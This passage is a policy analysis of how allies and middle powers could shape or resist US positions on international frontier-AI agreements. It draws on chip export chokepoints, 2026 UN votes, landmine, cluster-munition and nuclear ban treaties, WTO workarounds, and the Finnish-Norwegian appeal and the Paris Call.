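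South Korea has less freedom to refuse. Samsung and SK Hynix run large factories in China and need American permission to bring in equipment. In August 2025 the United States announced that it would end their open-ended permission, and it later offered annual approvals instead. A Korean government that opposed Washington over an AI treaty would have to consider that the companies might lose the next approval.

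Allies can also suffer if they go along with Washington. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, shortly after a new American rule put the company at risk of restrictions. China halted exports of Nexperia's chips, and European carmakers warned of shortages within weeks. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

The record suggests that allies can delay and narrow an American request but rarely refuse outright when it involves the most advanced equipment. This is weaker evidence of how they would act on AI treaties, because the Dutch and Japanese governments had their own worries about China's armed forces and partly wanted what Washington was asking for. They might resist much harder if Washington asked them to help defeat a safety agreement they supported.

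Chip controls help the United States block agreements indirectly. As long as China can't make enough advanced chips to export many of them, a small country that loses access to American chips has no other supplier. By restricting what China can buy, the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan therefore strengthen any American threat to cut such a country off.

### What allies could withhold from the United States

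No ally has tried to use a chokepoint against American AI developers, but a simple example shows roughly what one could achieve. Suppose those developers had 1 unit of computing power a year ago and have 3 now, so chip factories delivered 2 units during the year. At the same rate of growth, they would have 9 a year from now. If allies stopped selling new chip-making machines, the existing factories would deliver another 2 units, for a total of 5. If allies stopped selling finished chips, the total would stay at 3.

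The last column adds algorithms that become three times as efficient each year, as in MIRI's estimate:

| What allies withhold | Computing power after a year | Growth including better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 9 times |
| New chip-making machines | 5 | 5 times |
| Finished chips | 3 | 3 times |

Even a complete embargo would slow American developers without stopping them. The real effect would probably be smaller, because TSMC already makes some advanced chips in Arizona and factories that have just received new machines would keep increasing their output for a while.

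The United States could also retaliate with far more than tariffs. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on it for defence, and it is hard to imagine Taiwan cutting off its main arms supplier to enforce a training cap. American developers also control access to their models. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests new models before release, but for a time the Trump administration barred American laboratories from giving it early access. The administration lifted the block on 11 October 2026, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

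### Two votes at the United Nations

American allies have been much freer with their votes. In 2026 they voted against the United States on one AI text and alongside it on another:

| | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where | General Assembly | Its Second Committee, which covers economic matters |
| Proposal | Appoint 40 experts to the UN's scientific panel on AI | Affirm the UN's role in discussing non-military AI |
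| For | 117 | 79 |
| Against | 2 | 57 |
| Abstained | 2 | 47 |
| United States | Against | Against |
| European Union members | For | Against |
| China | For | For |

In August 2025 the Assembly had agreed to create the panel, so the vote on 12 February concerned only who would sit on it. The Assembly would normally have approved the list without a vote, but the United States asked for one. The US delegate called the panel and the related Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. She also objected to how the UN had chosen the experts and said Washington would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, Shorouk News reported.

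Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, though Ukraine supported the panel and was protesting against the expert Russia nominated. AP (2026) described the approval as overwhelming, but 72 of the 193 members did not take part in the vote.

The allies had good reasons to vote yes. Spain had led the negotiations on the panel with Costa Rica, and Estonia was co-chairing the Dialogue with El Salvador, so European governments would have been voting against their own work. A government that wanted independent evidence on AI could also support the panel without agreeing to any limit on American companies.

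Russia introduced the November draft with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. The sponsors promised support for the same panel and Dialogue in the draft's title, according to the Russian news site 72news. The committee voted on 24 November, and 72news lists Brazil, India and China among those in favour. Russian reports give 42 abstentions, but EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relays a UN press release, gives 47.

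Russia and Western governments gave different reasons for the dispute. The draft included a warning against a handful of companies and states monopolising AI and a call for wider access for developing countries. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said Western governments had resisted mainly on technology sharing and development aid, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before talks there had properly begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.

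Wider access for developing countries can't have been the whole problem. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti points out that in July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution asking for this, with the backing of 140 countries. The United States was one of them. Western governments found the language on monopolies harder to accept, and few of them wanted to hand Russia a diplomatic success during its war in Ukraine. The procedural complaint also has some merit, because European governments had helped design the panel and the Dialogue and didn't want Russia to redefine their work.

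The allies therefore don't seem to have moved towards the American position. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies, and it had opposed the panel and the Dialogue from the start of the year. The EU was defending them. If the General Assembly votes on renewing the Dialogue after its 2027 session, most of these governments will probably oppose the United States again.

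The votes also show that allied support matters more under some voting rules than others. In November the text needed only a simple majority, so 57 opponents couldn't stop it. They made up 42% of those voting for or against, enough to defeat it under a two-thirds rule. In February the opponents, the United States and Paraguay, made up less than 2%. In a treaty body that decides by two-thirds, the United States could block a change with its allies' support but almost never without it.

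The full General Assembly was due to consider Russia's text in December. It has the same 193 members as the committee, so the result is unlikely to be very different.

### Landmines and cluster munitions

Governments that can't get past a veto in one forum can negotiate in another, as supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons may yet do. The landmine treaty began this way. In 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed by consensus on new limits for landmines, but not on a ban. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a treaty banning them.

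Governments negotiated the Mine Ban Treaty in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States attended and asked for changes, including an exception for its mines in Korea. The other governments refused, and President Clinton did not sign the treaty, which 122 states signed that December.

The Oslo governments had learned that they did not need American approval. Many other countries later joined the treaty, which had 166 parties by mid-2025. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join.

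Some countries outside the Mine Ban Treaty changed their conduct anyway. The legal trade in antipersonnel mines almost disappeared, and most of the countries that made them stopped. The United States has used hardly any since 1991. But it stopped exporting them in 1992, before the treaty existed, so the treaty can't explain all of the change. Barack Obama limited US use of mines to Korea, Donald Trump lifted the limit, and Joe Biden restored it but then approved sending mines to Ukraine in November 2024. Russia, which never joined the treaty, has laid mines across much of Ukraine since 2022.

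The ban on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs, came about the same way. After talks in the consensus forum failed in 2006 to produce a mandate for a ban, Norway invited willing governments to Oslo, and 107 governments adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. About 110 states belong to it.

The United States didn't attend the Dublin conference, but its allies protected some of its interests there. Britain, Canada, Australia and others wanted to keep fighting alongside American forces that might use cluster munitions, so Article 21 of the treaty allows members to take part in joint operations with non-members. A leading state can influence a treaty it rejects if its allies need to keep working with it. Allies that relied on American AI in their armed forces or hospitals would have a similar reason to ask for exceptions in an AI treaty.

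After the ban, the United States backed a weaker agreement on cluster munitions in the old forum, which would also have covered Russia and China. In 2011 about 50 states blocked it, mostly supporters of the ban who feared that the agreement would make the weapons respectable again. These supporters had earlier left the forum to escape a veto. Whether blocking the agreement was the better choice is debatable, because it protected the stricter rule but gave up some limits on the countries with the largest stocks.

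The treaty affected at least one American company. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them. Orders had fallen, and the company said the political climate made it hard to get foreign sales approved. Banks and pension funds in several member countries had also stopped investing in producers. The US government still had its existing stock, and in July 2023 it began supplying cluster munitions to Ukraine.

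Both treaties have now lost members on or near Russia's border. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty that December, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five said the threat from Russia, which was bound by neither treaty, had changed their security. They were only 3% of the landmine treaty's parties, but were among the members for which the ban had become most burdensome.

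An AI agreement without the United States or China could lose members for the same reason. A government might accept a training cap while its rivals were only slightly ahead, then leave as their lead grew and their models threatened its security.

### The nuclear ban

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons went further than the other two, because no country with nuclear weapons took part. In July 2017, 122 governments voted for it. The Netherlands, the only NATO member at the conference, voted against it, and Singapore abstained. The treaty entered into force in January 2021 and had more than 70 parties by the end of 2025. None of these parties has nuclear weapons or relies on American ones for its defence.

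The United States tried and failed to stop the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. In October 2020, shortly before the treaty reached the 50 ratifications it needed, American officials urged governments that had joined to withdraw, in a letter, but none did. The pressure failed partly because these governments had no nuclear weapons or nuclear alliances to give up, so Washington had little to offer or withhold.

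The treaty's members have also had little to offer or withhold. No nuclear-armed state has reduced its arsenal because of the ban. Kazakhstan and Namibia, both members, mine roughly half of the world's uranium, but the treaty allows them to sell it for power stations. If they stopped selling it, electricity companies would suffer long before weapons programmes did, because the main nuclear powers already hold large stocks of weapons material.

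Supporters answer that the ban is meant to make nuclear weapons less acceptable over decades, and some investment funds have excluded companies that make them. Five years is too short to show that this won't work. But a process that takes decades would be far too slow for frontier AI. By the UN panel's figures, the size of the software tasks that agents can handle would double about eight to fifteen times in five years.

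### Trade agreements that bypass a veto

States can also keep an existing agreement working among themselves, since the Vienna Convention allows some parties to a treaty to change how it applies between them. The World Trade Organization (WTO) shows how states can get around an obstructive leading state this way.

WTO members can appeal against a ruling in a trade dispute. Every member must approve the appointment of the judges who hear appeals, and the United States began blocking appointments in 2017, complaining that the judges exceeded their powers. By December 2019 too few judges were left to hear a case, so a country that lost a dispute could stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing.

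In 2020 the European Union, China, Canada, Australia and others agreed to settle appeals in their disputes with one another through arbitration, which WTO rules already allowed. Japan and Britain joined later, and by 2025 the members accounted for more than half of world trade. Arbitrators have issued binding decisions under the arrangement, including one in 2025 on a European complaint about Chinese courts.

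The arrangement covers only disputes between its members, so the United States can still appeal to the empty court. In 2021 the EU gave itself the power to impose trade penalties on a country that blocks a ruling in this way. Access to the European market gives the EU some influence over countries outside the arrangement.

The Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact, survived an American exit in a similar way. The United States left in January 2017, and the other eleven members signed a revised version in March 2018. They suspended 22 provisions, many of which American negotiators had demanded, including some on drug patents. The members could restore these provisions if the United States returned, but until then it had lost concessions it had already won. Members of an AI agreement could use the same method to make refusal less attractive, for instance by suspending protections for American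 developers' trade secrets until the United States joined.

### What middle powers have proposed for AI

In September 2026 President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint appeal for control of frontier AI models (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission supported it (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list of supporters (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

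The leaders asked developers to accept mandatory tests before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore creating a new institution that could set standards, help with verification and call governments together when AI systems reach certain levels of ability.

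The signatories could carry out part of the appeal without the United States. Each could require tests before a company sells a model in its market, but verifying training runs in Texas would still take American cooperation. SBS's *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져* reports that the appeal doesn't ask anyone to slow down or stop development. The appeal also leaves the levels of ability for later talks.

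Stubb told Politico that he would personally prefer something like the International Atomic Energy Agency inside the UN. He also wanted to keep other options open so that nobody rejected the idea just because it was part of the UN. Støre suggested that the G7 and the G20, a larger group of major economies, might take it up. These remarks suggest that both still hope to bring in the United States, which makes them less likely to threaten to withhold anything from it.

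On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France tried to reach the companies directly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) sets out the governments' side of the resulting Paris Call. Seven companies took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), developers promised to disclose known risks, provide ways to interrupt their models, and have those models tested for misuse and loss of control. A public register would list results that weren't sensitive.

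*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA says the Paris Call lacks enforcement power. The criticism is fair, because the French government announced no timetable and no penalties, so a company that broke its promise would lose little beyond its reputation. Still, France obtained commitments from American developers without asking Washington to ratify anything. France and its partners could later make some of those promises conditions for selling in their markets.

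Some researchers want middle powers to build frontier AI themselves. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) proposes that a group of "bridge powers" share computing infrastructure and specialised data, and attract leading researchers back home. The bridge powers would focus on promising methods that need less scale, and on industries that want reliable AI under their own control, rather than try to match the largest developers' spending everywhere.

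Computing power is the obvious difficulty. According to the UN panel's figures, if all the countries outside the United States and China pooled their largest AI supercomputers, which they will not do, they would have about two-thirds as much computing power as China and less than a seventh as much as the United States. That might be enough to train a good model, because no single American developer has the whole American share, but it would leave no computing power for anyone else to use.

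A successful joint project would make its members less dependent on American models and freer to vote against the United States. It would also add another frontier developer, whose home governments might oppose a training cap for the same reasons as the United States. Middle powers would need to decide whether they want a way to restrain the leading states or to share their position.

Belfield proposes an international agency that would check each country's rules for frontier developers. States without approved rules couldn't import the advanced AI chips needed to train large models, so countries would have a strong reason to join. He also suggests that the United States and its allies eventually run frontier training as a joint project.

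This would work well against a country that needs to import chips, but much less well against the United States, whose companies design them. Belfield assumes American leadership throughout, so his scheme would make the American veto stronger. He also accepts that the case for it would weaken if better algorithms or training spread across many sites made huge concentrations of chips less important.

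### When members can reach a developer abroad

A group of states can always set rules for its own markets, its governments' purchases and its companies' sales. Whether those rules change frontier training elsewhere depends on how badly the developers there need those markets, government contracts or products. The cluster munitions ban affected Textron because the company needed foreign customers and approval for its sales. The states behind the nuclear ban had no comparable leverage.

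The European market alone may give members enough leverage to require tests before sale, as the American companies that signed the EU's code of practice showed. For a training cap, members would probably also need to control supplies of advanced chips and the machines that make them, and to a lesser extent the data centres that American developers use abroad. In 2025, OpenAI announced a very large data centre in the United Arab Emirates, which signed the September appeal. The country could refuse to host training runs above a cap, but OpenAI could move them to the United States.

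A state that controls a chokepoint can still lose more than it gains by using it. Suppose American acceptance of a cap is worth 30 to the Dutch government, and the Netherlands would lose 10 by stopping ASML's sales to American factories, whether or not the pressure works. The government should try if it thinks the chance of success is above one-third. If the Netherlands would lose another 10 from American retaliation, the chance must be above two-thirds, and if it would lose another 20 or more, the government should never try.

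Other members could change that calculation by sharing the cost. If they paid the Netherlands 10 to cover its lost sales, it would again be willing to act at a one-third chance despite retaliation costing 10. Neither the September appeal nor the Paris Call offers such compensation. A coalition serious about restraining American or Chinese developers would have to decide how to protect the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea before asking any of them to stop selling.
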